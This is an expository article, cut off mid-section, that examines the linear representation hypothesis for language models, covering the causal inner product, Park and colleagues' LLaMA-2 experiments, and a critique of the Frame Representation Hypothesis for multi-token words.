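# The linear representation hypothesis for multi-token words: word frames, concept vectors and the limits of averaging

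## Tokens, concepts and the claim that concepts are directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a language model stores concepts as directions in a space of vectors. A concept here is a property such as "female", "plural" or "French", which can change while the rest of a word's meaning stays the same. If the claim holds, researchers can read and alter a model's concepts with little more than addition and dot products. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) gave the claim a precise mathematical form, but only for words that are a single entry in the model's vocabulary, which excludes most words in a dictionary. Later work either represents a longer word as an ordered list of vectors, one per piece, or uses the single vector that the model computes after processing the whole word.

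### Tokens and two kinds of vector

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that tokens are assigned to frequent letter sequences, because longer tokens mean fewer prediction steps per answer, and that they need not match syllables, prefixes or other linguistic units. Vocabularies have grown. Meta's LLaMA-2, released in 2023, has 32,000 tokens, while the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) lists 128,256 for Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2. OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 200,000. Common words have their own tokens, while rarer words are split into several. For example, LLaMA-2's tokenizer splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess".

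Each token y has an unembedding vector, written u(y). Training sets the numbers in this vector, which then stay the same for every text. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ordered-list approach, gives a range of 1,024 to 16,384 numbers per vector in practice.

A hidden state is a different thing. As the model works through a text, each of its layers computes a vector at each position, and that vector depends on everything that came before. The token "bank" has the same unembedding vector in every sentence, but the hidden state at "bank" differs between "the river bank" and "the savings bank". Write h(x) for the hidden state that the last layer produces at the end of a text x. The model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of h(x) with that token's unembedding vector, and a formula called the softmax turns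 the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·u(y)) / Σ exp(h(x)·u(z)), with the sum running over all tokens z.

So after "Long live the", a well-trained model produces a hidden state with a large dot product with u(king). The last hidden state faces forward, to the token that comes next. (Park and colleagues write λ(x) for h(x) and call it an embedding, a word that most other papers keep for the table of vectors at the model's input.)

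One line of algebra carries much of what follows. The sum in the softmax is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

log [p(queen | x) / p(king | x)] = h(x)·(u(queen) − u(king)).

The model's logit for "queen" minus its logit for "king" equals the dot product of the context-dependent hidden state and the fixed difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors.

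### What "linear" can mean

The idea is older than today's models. In 2013, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman" in the word vectors of a small recurrent network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the present use of the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. The survey's Google Scholar count rises from five works in total up to 2022 to 612 by December 2025. The 2022 paper also described superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by using overlapping directions. Any one vector is then a sum of many concepts, so reading one concept out of it picks up some interference from others.

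The term has become loose through heavy use. Lee and colleagues adopt an existing distinction between a strong version, which holds that a network represents all its features as directions, and a weak version, which holds that it represents some of them this way. Known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle, count against the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because other concepts may still be directions even if one is not.

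Park and colleagues divided the hypothesis differently, into three senses based on how a researcher uses the direction. In the first, u(queen) − u(king), u(woman) − u(man) and all similar difference vectors should point the same way. In the second, which concerns measurement, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state) should give the probability that the next word is, say, French. In the third, which concerns steering, adding a suitable vector to the hidden state should change the concept in the output and leave other concepts alone.

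To connect these, they define a concept by counterfactual pairs, two words that differ only in the concept of interest, such as king and queen for male⇒female. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely of the other. English⇒French and male⇒female qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations; English⇒French and English⇒Russian do not, because a word cannot be in French and in Russian at once. The concept vector s is then the average difference over n pairs,

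s ∝ (1/n) Σ [u(yᵢ with the concept) − u(yᵢ without it)],

rescaled to length one. The averaging has a purpose beyond smoothing out noise. A single pair does not settle which concept it illustrates: as a forum version of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out, king and queen are also a word in k and a word in q, and neighbouring cards in a deck. Only a set of pairs narrows it down to gender.

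If all the differences really are parallel, the other two senses follow. By the log-odds equation above, the dot product of h(x) with s gives the model's log-odds of "queen" over "king", "woman" over "man" and so on, up to a positive factor that varies from pair to pair. So s works as a probe without training. It also avoids a problem with trained probes: if French text happened to be mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French could also partly detect maleness, while the s for French would not. A steering vector v for the concept needs a positive dot product with s, so that adding v to the hidden state raises the concept. It also needs a dot product of zero with the concept vector of every causally separable concept, so that those concepts don't change.

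### Why raw cosines are arbitrary

Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The trouble is that a model's predictions do not determine the cosines between its vectors. Take any invertible matrix A and any constant vector b, and replace every unembedding vector and every final hidden state by

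u′(y) = A u(y) + b and h′(x) = A⁻ᵀ h(x),

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The new dot product is h′(x)·u′(y) = h(x)·u(y) + h(x)·A⁻¹b. The matrix has cancelled itself out. The extra term does not involve y, so it adds the same amount to every token's score, and the softmax removes it. Every probability for every text is what it was before. Training rewards a model only for its probabilities, so nothing in the training objective prefers the old vectors to the new ones.

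A can greatly change the cosines between concept vectors. Suppose two concept vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular, and A sends (p, q) to (p + 10q, q). The vectors become (1, 0) and (10, 1), with a cosine of 0.995. Adding the constant can also change the cosines between unembedding vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are opposites, but adding (0, 10) to both raises their cosine from −1 to 0.98. The constant doesn't affect differences between word vectors, because it cancels in the subtraction. It does affect an average over the vectors of single words, so anyone who builds concepts that way has to subtract the mean of the whole vocabulary first.

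Raw cosines can still work in a particular model. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue from a simplified model of next-token prediction that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, tends to reach solutions where independent concepts are nearly perpendicular in the ordinary sense. If so, raw cosines work because of a tendency in training that is not guaranteed to hold for every model.

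### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues look for a different inner product (a generalised dot product, which defines length and angle), one that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. In principle, one could solve for it using the vectors of a great many concepts, but that would take far more concepts than anyone has pairs for. They therefore add an assumption about the vocabulary. If a token is drawn at random, with every token equally likely, learning that it is French tells you next to nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman, and they assume that the same holds for any two separable concepts. The tokens need to be equally likely because such concepts may well be correlated in actual text.

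The assumption ties the unknown inner product to something measurable, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. To compute it, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) spells out, one subtracts the mean vector from every token's vector and then averages the products of their coordinates over the vocabulary. The assumption still does not pin down a unique answer. In d dimensions, d positive numbers remain free, and Park and colleagues say plainly that they have no principle for choosing them. They set all of them to 1, which gives

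⟨s, t⟩ = sᵀ M t, with M = Cov(u)⁻¹.

This is the causal inner product. Equivalently, one can multiply every vector by Cov(u) to the power −½, which is called whitening, and then use ordinary dot products. Whitening shrinks the directions along which tokens differ a lot and stretches those along which they differ little, so that the token vectors are spread equally in every direction. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), a study of how language concepts affect one another, also states the causal inner product in this form.

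It removes the arbitrariness. Under the change of coordinates above, s becomes As, t becomes At, and the covariance becomes A Cov(u) Aᵀ. Substituting these into the formula cancels every A and leaves sᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ t, so two researchers using different coordinates for the same model would get the same number.

Multiplying a concept vector s by the same matrix gives a steering vector, v = Cov(u)⁻¹ s. The dot product of v with another concept's vector is the causal inner product of the two concept vectors. This is zero if the concepts are separable, so steering with v leaves the other concept unchanged.

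All of this concerns the model's output. The covariance describes a fixed table of token vectors, and *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the causal inner product on this point with one defined on vectors that change with the input. Lee and colleagues add that the theorems cover only the last layer, because the softmax formula connects only the last hidden state to the unembedding vectors. Citing the theorems to support a direction in a middle layer goes beyond what Park and colleagues proved.

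### The LLaMA-2 experiment

Park and colleagues tested the theory on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. Ten of the concepts concern verbs (accept⇒accepts, begin⇒beginner), four are translations between languages, and the rest include country⇒capital, male⇒female, noun⇒plural and frequent⇒infrequent. The source of the word pairs is slightly unclear. According to the main text, 22 concepts came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a standard collection of word analogies. According to the appendix, ChatGPT-4 generated the pairs for eight concepts and a file of world capitals supplied another, which leaves 18 for the test set. The samples are small, with 63 pairs for noun⇒plural, 11 for male⇒female and four for pronoun⇒possessive.

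For each pair, they computed the concept vector from all the other pairs and measured how far the held-out pair's difference pointed along it. They measured the differences of 100,000 random word pairs in the same way for comparison. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs aligned with the concept vector much more than the random ones did. The exception was thing⇒part, which includes pairs such as bus and seats.

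They then tested the other two senses. The French⇒Spanish vector, built from word pairs alone, separated passages of French Wikipedia from passages of Spanish Wikipedia. As expected, the male⇒female vector did not. For steering, they started with "Long live the", which the model most often continues with "king", and added increasing multiples of the male⇒female steering vector. "Queen" became the most likely next word, and "king" fell out of the top five. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the largest multiple ranked "woman" first and "queen" second, so the vector shifted the output toward female words without making the exact counterpart of "king" the most likely. The steering tests are narrow because they use only fifteen sentence openings, all of which call for "king".

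Every word in these pairs has to be a single token. The tokenizer splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so u(princess) does not exist, and Park and colleagues dropped such pairs. Multi-token words still cause problems, because some of them start with a token that is also a whole word. The French words "bas" and "est" are single tokens, but the tokenizer also uses them to start "basalt" and "estuary", so each token's unembedding vector has to cover both uses. The researchers report in the appendix that this adds a lot of noise to the results.

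### How much the right angles prove

The experiment also produced a grid of causal inner products between all 27 concept vectors. Most were close to zero, with blocks of larger values among the verb concepts and among the language pairs. Park and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that the inner product reflects meaning.

The near-zero cosines are weak evidence, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/√4096, or 0.016. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to later results on categories and hierarchies from the same line of work, calling the orthogonality there trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. According to Lee and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues also argue that whitening can make random vectors almost perpendicular without any causal separability.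 The held-out alignments are much better evidence, because chance produces values near zero and a clear positive value on a pair left out of the average therefore needs an explanation.

It is less clear whether whitening helps. In LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product already captured most of the semantic structure, which surprised Park and colleagues. Its clearest failure was frequent⇒infrequent, which overlapped with many concepts it should have been independent of, and whitening substantially reduced those overlaps. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not capture the semantic structure, but the causal inner product did. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whitening for a different purpose, transferring concept directions between languages, and found no benefit across 17 models and four language pairs. The causal inner product seems to be a well-motivated convention that helps in some models,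 but no one has shown that the models themselves use this geometry.

### A family of hypotheses

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalise the coordinate argument in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They hold that researchers have not stated a claim about representations until they specify which changes of coordinates count as mere redescription. (Mathematicians call a set of such changes, together with how each one moves the vectors, a group action.) Researchers must also name the kind of object the claim is about, the procedure that produces it and the property asserted of it. By that standard, the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support another.

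Difference vectors and probes show why, because they change differently when the coordinates of a space change. If the coordinates change by a matrix A, a difference between two vectors also changes by A, but a probe must change by A⁻ᵀ to give the same readings. Both are stored as lists of d numbers, and people routinely compare them by cosine or use a probe's weights as a steering vector. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts probes into differences consistently under all invertible matrices is the one that sends everything to zero. An inner product does supply a conversion, which is the purpose of the causal inner product, but the result depends on which inner product is chosen. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give a similar warning, based on the theory of superposition, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation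 Hypothesis?* They show that the direction that stores a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost perpendicular, unless the lengths of both are also bounded to be near 1.

Yao and colleagues also classify common measurements by which transformations preserve them. Any invertible matrix preserves the span of a set of vectors and its exact rank (the number of independent directions in it). Cosines and angles are preserved only by rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, and lengths and distances only by rotations and reflections. Adding the constant b to a list of raw token vectors can change their rank. For example, (1, 0) and (2, 0) are linearly dependent because they lie on one line through the origin, but adding (0, 1) to both makes them independent. Yao and colleagues therefore specify that rank be measured on vectors from which the mean has been removed.

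The exact form of the hypothesis, that all these differences are parallel, doesn't depend on an inner product, because an invertible matrix keeps parallel vectors parallel. But differences in real models are only roughly parallel, and measuring how close they come requires a cosine or some similar score. The evidence for the hypothesis therefore depends on which inner product is chosen.

One can object that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles in it are real facts about those weights. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that such facts describe only those weights, and that any broader claim requires showing the same geometry across several training runs, which researchers rarely do. That seems right, and it applies to the LLaMA-2 results, which come from a single trained model.

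### Words in a dictionary and words in text

Collecting counterfactual pairs by hand does not scale to thousands of concepts, so later work turned to WordNet, a lexical database that groups words into synsets, which are sets of words that share one meaning. For example, "car", "automobile" and "auto" belong to the synset car.n.01, labeled for the first dictionary sense of "car" as a noun. The members of a synset are lemmas, or dictionary forms, so "run" also stands for "runs", "ran" and "running". A lemma with several meanings belongs to several synsets. The Open Multilingual WordNet links synsets across languages, so car.n.01 also contains the Spanish "coche" and "automóvil". Park and colleagues used pairs of words that differ in one respect, whereas WordNet provides sets of words that have something in common, so a concept built from it is an average over the members of a set. WordNet also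 cannot represent a concept like accept⇒accepted, because both forms fall under one lemma.

Valois and colleagues report that for most models, fewer than 1% of the lemmas in multilingual WordNet are single tokens, so the single-token restriction excludes nearly all of them. They conclude that most words consist of several tokens. This is true of dictionary entries, but the figure is so low partly because many entries are compounds or phrases, which make up most of the lemmas with five or more tokens. A phrase often cannot be a single token. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) notes that GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, forbids tokens that cross a space, so even "of the" takes at least two.

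Running text is quite different, because common words recur often and have their own tokens. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual training dataset, defines fertility as the average number of tokens per word of text, and the proportion of continued words as the share of words that take two or more tokens. For the tokenizer of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, *Tokka-Bench* (2026) reports a fertility of 1.3 in English, 1.5 in French and 1.7 in German. Since every split word adds at least one extra token, a fertility of 1.3 means at most about 30% of English words in text are split. For Czech and Polish, fertility is between 2.2 and 3.7, depending on the tokenizer.

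A smaller count in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) shows a similar gap between languages. Llama 3.1 has single tokens for 55 of the 75 English words counted and 17 of the 64 German ones. Gemma 2, whose vocabulary is twice as large, has single tokens for 66 of the English words and 33 of the German ones. The word list is hand-picked, so these shares are not estimates for text in general.

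A theory of single tokens covers most of the words needed to predict everyday English, but far fewer in other languages and very few of the words in a dictionary. Valois and colleagues give the example of the concept "vegetarian", which belongs only to multi-token words such as "meatless" and "herbivore". Park and colleagues' formula has no single-token words to average for such a concept.

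## Writing a word as an ordered list of token vectors

Valois and colleagues represent a multi-token word by listing the unembedding vectors of its tokens in order, rather than merging them into one vector. Their Frame Representation Hypothesis holds that language models represent a word as a frame, an ordered list of linearly independent vectors, and a concept as an average of the frames of words that share it. They posted the first version in December 2024 and published a revised one in October 2025.

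### Word frames

Suppose a tokenizer splits a word into t tokens, w₁ to wₜ. The word matrix has their unembedding vectors as its columns:

W = (u(w₁) u(w₂) … u(wₜ)).

If each vector has d numbers, W has d rows and t columns. In LLaMA-2, where d is 4,096, "princess" has a 4,096 × 2 matrix, with u(prin) in the first column and u(cess) in the second. A single-token word has one column, so the original theory covers the case t = 1.

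Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are independent, but adding (2, 3, 0) makes the list dependent, because the new vector is twice the first plus three times the second. A k-frame is an ordered list of k independent vectors. Equivalently, it is a d × k matrix whose rank (the number of independent columns) is k. W is therefore a frame if its rank is t, and the hypothesis is that this holds for words in general.

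All the k-frames in d dimensions form a space called the non-compact Stiefel manifold, St(k, d). A manifold is a space that looks flat at close range, as the surface of the Earth does, and on which distances and shortest paths can be defined. "Non-compact" means that the vectors can have any length above zero and need not be perpendicular. Words with different numbers of tokens belong to different spaces, so Valois and colleagues join the spaces for every length up to the longest word into one "Word Space", whose origin is an empty frame with no vectors. Actual words are only scattered points in this space, because a finite vocabulary allows a finite number of token lists of each length. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, for example, allows about 66 billion two-token lists. The continuous space is useful mainly because an average of several word frames usually falls between the points.

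"Frame" also has an established meaning in linguistics. In Charles Fillmore's frame semantics, a frame is the background knowledge a reader needs to understand a word. For "buy", this is a transaction with a buyer, a seller, goods and money. Valois and colleagues note that they do not use the term in this sense.

The other meaning, from signal processing, is easier to confuse with theirs. There, a frame is a set of vectors that spans the whole space, usually with more vectors than dimensions. For example, three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, form a frame. The dot products of a point with any two of them determine the point, so an engineer can lose one of the three measurements and still recover the point. This redundancy helps with error correction, but it makes the vectors linearly dependent, which a k-frame forbids. Valois and colleagues cite two introductions to redundant frames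 as earlier uses of k-frames, but the results in those introductions do not carry over to k-frames. Four token vectors cannot span a space with thousands of dimensions, so the frame of a four-token word is not a frame in the signal-processing sense.

### What an average of tokens loses

The case for an ordered list rests on two tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary, "ad" and "mit". Each is also a word, since "ad" is short for "advertisement" and "mit" is Polish for "myth". Gemma 2's tokenizer splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and it splits the Spanish "mitad", which means "half", into the same tokens in the opposite order. Addition ignores order, so

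u(ad) + u(mit) = u(mit) + u(ad),

and the two words get the same sum and the same average. The plane through the two vectors is also the same for both words. The matrices (u(ad) u(mit)) and (u(mit) u(ad)) are different.

This rules out plain averages, but other ways of representing a word as a single vector can depend on token order. For example, counting the first token twice gives "admit" the vector 2u(ad) + u(mit) and "mitad" the vector 2u(mit) + u(ad), which differ unless the two tokens have the same vector. The hidden state that a model computes after reading the whole word is also a single vector, and it can depend on token order too.

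Averaging has a more common problem than reversed words. The token "ad" also starts "advertisement" and "adventure", so many unrelated words share u(ad). Valois and colleagues argue that the average of u(ad) and u(mit) is unlikely to represent the meaning of "admit", which seems right. But the frame contains the same two vectors, and neither is specific to "admit". The frame preserves the word's tokens and their order, much as a spelling does, but that doesn't establish whether it also captures the word's meaning.

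The softmax formula gives a better reason to keep the tokens apart. To write "admit" after a text x, a model predicts "ad" first and then predicts "mit" from the longer text. The log-probability of the whole word is therefore

log p(admit | x) = h(x)·u(ad) + h(x, ad)·u(mit) − log Z₁ − log Z₂,

where h(x, ad) is the hidden state after the model has added "ad", and Z₁ and Z₂ are the sums in the softmax at the two steps. Each column of the word matrix is multiplied by a different hidden state. If the hidden state were the same at both steps, the sum u(ad) + u(mit) would be enough to compute the first two terms. Because it changes, the calculation needs both vectors and their order. So the word matrix is a natural object on the output side of the model, though the hidden states do the work of making "mit" likely after "ad".

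### The argument against collinear tokens

The vectors in an ordered list need not be linearly independent, so the hypothesis needs a separate reason for independence. Valois and colleagues start with pairs of tokens. Two vectors a and b are collinear if b = αa for some number α. They argue that the softmax would then give one token a higher probability than the other for every input, so the less probable token could never be the model's top prediction. But every token the model has learned must be the best choice in some context, so they conclude that no two token vectors are collinear.

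The step about the softmax is wrong as it stands. The difference between the two scores is

h·b − h·a = (α − 1)(h·a).

Its sign depends on h·a, which can be positive for one text and negative for another. Either token can therefore score higher than the other, unless α is 1, in which case they always tie.

When α is negative, two tokens with collinear vectors can each be the top prediction for some hidden state, so a third token does not always beat one of them. For example, take a vocabulary of four tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first two are collinear, and so are the last two. Each token is the top prediction when the hidden state equals its own vector, because it then scores 1 and the others score 0 or −1.

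For positive α, the answer depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the token vectors. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around nails. If the origin is inside the hull, every nonzero hidden state h gives at least one token a positive score. Now suppose that b = 2a. When h·a is positive, b scores higher than a, and when h·a is zero or negative, some token with a positive score does. So a can never be the top prediction, as the argument requires.

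If the origin is outside the hull, the argument fails here too. Let a = (1, 0), b = (2, 0) and c = (1.5, 1). The hidden state (1, 0) makes b the top token, and (0, 1) makes c the top token. For (−1, 0), the scores are −1 for a, −2 for b and −1.5 for c, so a is the top token.

But the softmax does not fix the position of the origin, because adding a constant vector b to every unembedding vector leaves the probabilities alone. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) treats this freedom in general, as a whole set of score tables that yield the same probabilities. The freedom is enough to make any two tokens collinear. Pick any tokens y and z with different vectors, and add u(z) − 2u(y) to every vector in the vocabulary. Then

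u′(y) = u(z) − u(y) and u′(z) = 2(u(z) − u(y)),

so the new vector for z is exactly twice the new vector for y. The altered model gives the same probability as the original to every token after every text. No fact about what a model predicts can therefore imply that its raw token vectors are not collinear.

Part of the argument holds if one first centres the token vectors. Valois and colleagues subtract the vocabulary's average vector from every token's vector, which puts the origin inside the convex hull of the centred vectors. If every token can be the top prediction, the argument then rules out one token's vector being a positive multiple of another's, but not two vectors pointing in opposite directions.

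### Can every token be the top prediction?

In the first version of the paper, Valois and colleagues assumed that every token in the vocabulary is the best choice in some context, and called this fundamental to the design of language models. In the published version, they limit the assumption to tokens that the model has learned, because a vocabulary may contain tokens that training never covered properly.

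*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) showed how the stronger assumption can fail. It proved that a token can never be the top prediction if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the vocabulary's token vectors. Such a vector is a weighted average of other token vectors, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores, which cannot exceed the largest of them. This holds regardless of how much text the model was trained on or how good its other layers are.

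Demeter and colleagues also looked for the effect in two kinds of small recurrent network, with vectors of 50, 100 and 200 numbers. In the plainer network with 50 numbers, the 500 interior words that reached the highest probabilities over the training text had an average maximum of 0.004%, compared with 44.3% for the top 500 words not classed as interior. In the other kind of network, the interior figure rose from 0.4% at 50 numbers to 40% at 200, so the effect faded as the vectors got longer. The number of interior words is less informative, because they used an approximate method and adjusted it until it classified at least 1,000 words as interior.

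An exact test came from Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. For a token y, leaving aside the constant that some models add to each token's score, they search for a hidden state h such that

(u(z) − u(y))·h < 0 for every other token z.

If one exists, y can be the top prediction. If the search proves that none exists, y cannot. They found no such unreachable tokens in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2, but did find some in 13 of 143 translation models. Nearly all of these were stray characters or other noise, and only two were word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied their code to two more models and found none. Their condition involves only differences between token vectors, so moving the origin does not affect it. (They mention collinear vectors in a footnote,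 as another way for an output layer to lose rank, and set that case aside.)

The assumption about top predictions is probably close to true in large models, and it is very easy to satisfy. Two dimensions are enough for any number of tokens, because points on a circle are all corners of their convex hull. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that, with two or more dimensions, a small output layer does not by itself stop a model from giving the most likely token almost exactly the right probability. Random vectors satisfy the assumption too. For 10,000 tokens with random weights, Grivas and colleagues expect no unreachable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions. *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens.

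The full ranking of the tokens is much more constrained than which token comes first. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) gave seven tokens random vectors in three dimensions and found that only 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings could occur. They also note that random points in high dimensions are likely to all be corners of their hull, even when there are many more points than dimensions. So we learn very little about how training has arranged the vectors from the fact that every token can come first.

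The lengths of the token vectors might rule out more collinear pairs than the top-prediction argument does. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) hypothesizes that the token vectors of large models lie near the surface of a sphere centered at the origin. If they lay exactly on it, they would all have the same length, so two collinear vectors would have to be identical or exact opposites. The hypothesis would need to be checked in each trained model.

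Even if some hidden state would make a token the top prediction, the model may never produce that state. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes a search for barely trained tokens, using repetitive prompts that lead a model to give ordinary tokens a high probability. In one run, 191 of 49,575 tokens (about 0.4%) stayed below 1% probability. Exceptions like these justify the narrower wording in the published paper, but that wording makes the assumption harder to test because someone has to decide separately which tokens count as learned.

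### The rank test

Even if no two vectors in a word are collinear, three of them can be linearly dependent, as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are. Valois and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that word matrices have full rank. One reason they give is that if a word's vectors were dependent, one could remove the redundant ones and get a second representation of the same word. But an ordered list already represents a word uniquely if no two tokens share a vector. Suppose a tokenizer splits "bonbon" into "bon" and "bon". The matrix has two identical columns and a rank of 1, yet it still identifies the word. Removing a column gives the representation of "bon", not a second representation of "bonbon".

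They then test the assumption on the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families by computing the rank of the matrix for every lemma in the multilingual WordNet that belongs to a language the model supports. Lemmas of up to three or four tokens almost always have full rank, the highest rank possible. They report that over 99% of words have full rank, and in one place give the figure as 99.8%. Longer lemmas fall below full rank more often, and in Phi 3 the rank falls quickly beyond five tokens.

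Valois and colleagues intend these percentages to apply to words, not to the compounds and phrases that dominate at five or more tokens. The published version adds this qualification to the plot's caption. The number of tokens is only a rough guide to whether something is a word, since a long technical term may take six tokens and a two-word phrase may take two. In their later experiments, Valois and colleagues use only lemmas of up to four tokens so that the matrices have full rank.

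The result is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because random vectors would also pass. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions span a plane, and a third would have to lie exactly in that plane to be dependent on them. A plane has no volume in a 4,096-dimensional space, so the probability is zero. The same reasoning applies to each further vector, up to the 4,096th. Valois and colleagues use random frames for comparison in a different experiment, but they report no random baseline for rank.

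Random vectors are also typically far from linearly dependent. Software determines the rank of a matrix from its singular values, which measure how far the matrix stretches space in different directions. A singular value of zero means that the columns are dependent, and because of rounding errors, software also treats very small values as zero. For four random vectors of length one in 4,096 dimensions, the singular values are typically between about 0.97 and 1.03. In single precision, the numerical library NumPy by default reports a reduced rank for such a matrix only if its smallest singular value is less than about 0.05% of the largest. Trained token vectors are not random, and those of related tokens can be quite similar, but they would have to be extremely close to dependent to fail a test like this.

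A word fails the full-rank test whenever it contains the same token twice, because two identical columns are always linearly dependent. For example, "step by step" fails if the tokenizer uses the same token for both occurrences of "step". If every vector in the vocabulary were replaced with random numbers, words with a repeated token would still fail and all others would pass. Repetition is also consistent with the decline in the pass rate with length, since longer words have more chances to repeat a token.

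Repeated tokens may also explain Phi 3's lower ranks. Valois and colleagues attribute these ranks to the model's large share of lemmas with many tokens. But their plot already separates lemmas by token count, and having more six-token lemmas does not by itself lower the rank of a typical six-token lemma. A tokenizer that splits so many words into many tokens probably cuts them into shorter pieces, and short pieces recur more often within a word. Counting the failures that contain a repeated token would check this inference. If nearly all of them do, the test has measured a property of the tokenizers rather than of the trained vectors.

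The test also doesn't run the model. It uses only the tokenizer's split of each lemma and the fixed table of unembedding vectors. A newly initialised model with random vectors would produce ranks about as high. A high rank shows that the word matrices meet the definition of a frame, which the later mathematics relies on, but it doesn't show that a model represents a word as a list of token vectors when it reads or writes one.

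## Comparing words and averaging them into a concept frame

A list of token vectors identifies a word, but building a concept also requires measuring how similar two words are and averaging them. Valois and colleagues do both position by position, matching the first token of one word with the first token of the other, the second with the second, and so on.

Valois and colleagues postulate that, once the vocabulary's mean vector has been subtracted, each single token's vector is a weighted sum of concept vectors. Adding the vectors of many tokens that share a concept should therefore build up the shared part while the rest partly cancels. This yields a concept from a set of words with a common meaning, without pairs such as king and queen. For longer words, they apply the same idea to word matrices. Lee and colleagues list the Valois paper among works that assume the linear representation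 hypothesis as a method rather than test it.

### Frame correlation

Let A be a word with s tokens, whose vectors are a₁ to aₛ, and let B be a word with t tokens, b₁ to bₜ. If one word is shorter, pad its matrix on the right with columns of zeros. The distance between the words is then the ordinary distance between two tables of numbers: subtract one from the other, square the entries and add them up. Valois and colleagues measure lengths with M, the matrix of the causal inner product, and treat every token vector as having length one. The squared distance becomes

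d(A, B)² = s + t − 2 Σ aⱼᵀ M bⱼ,

where j runs from 1 to the smaller of s and t. The law of cosines turns this distance into a similarity score, with the empty frame as the origin. A word of s tokens lies at distance √s from the origin, so

ρ(A, B) = Σ aⱼᵀ M bⱼ / √(st).

The frame correlation of two single-token words is the cosine of their vectors. For two words with the same number of tokens, it is the average of the cosines at each position. Valois and colleagues expect values near 1 for "yeah" and "yes", near 0 for "yes" and "bubble", and below 0 for antonyms such as "yes" and "no". They report no measurements for these pairs. The negative value for antonyms is doubtful because "yes" and "no" can follow many of the same texts, so training may make their vectors similar.

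When two words differ in token length, their correlation is at most the square root of the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. This maximum is 0.82 for words of two and three tokens, and 0.5 for words of one and four tokens, even if they are synonyms.

The formula's name, the asymmetric Procrustes distance, is misleading. Valois and colleagues take it from two works on subspaces, which are the lines, planes and higher-dimensional spaces that sets of vectors span. Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, define the Procrustes distance between two subspaces by first rotating a basis of each until the bases line up as closely as possible. Mandolesi (2022), in *Asymmetric Metrics on the Full Grassmannian of Subspaces of Different Dimensions*, calls a distance asymmetric if the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from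 B to A. The word-frame formula has no rotation step and gives the same distance in both directions.

Token order can matter only if the rotation is left out. The lists (x, y) and (y, x) span the same plane, so every subspace distance between them is zero. In Yao and colleagues' terms, an invertible change of coordinates is a mere redescription for frame correlation, because M changes to compensate, but swapping or mixing a word's columns is not.

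### What position matching gets wrong

In the remaining examples, x, y, p and q are perpendicular unit vectors and M is the identity matrix, so every product is an ordinary dot product.

If x and y are perpendicular, the frames (x, y) and (y, x) have the correlation (x·y + y·x)/2 = 0, although their sums are identical. This case motivated the ordered list. For example, if the vectors of "ad" and "mit" are close to perpendicular, "admit" and "mitad" have a correlation near zero and count as unrelated.

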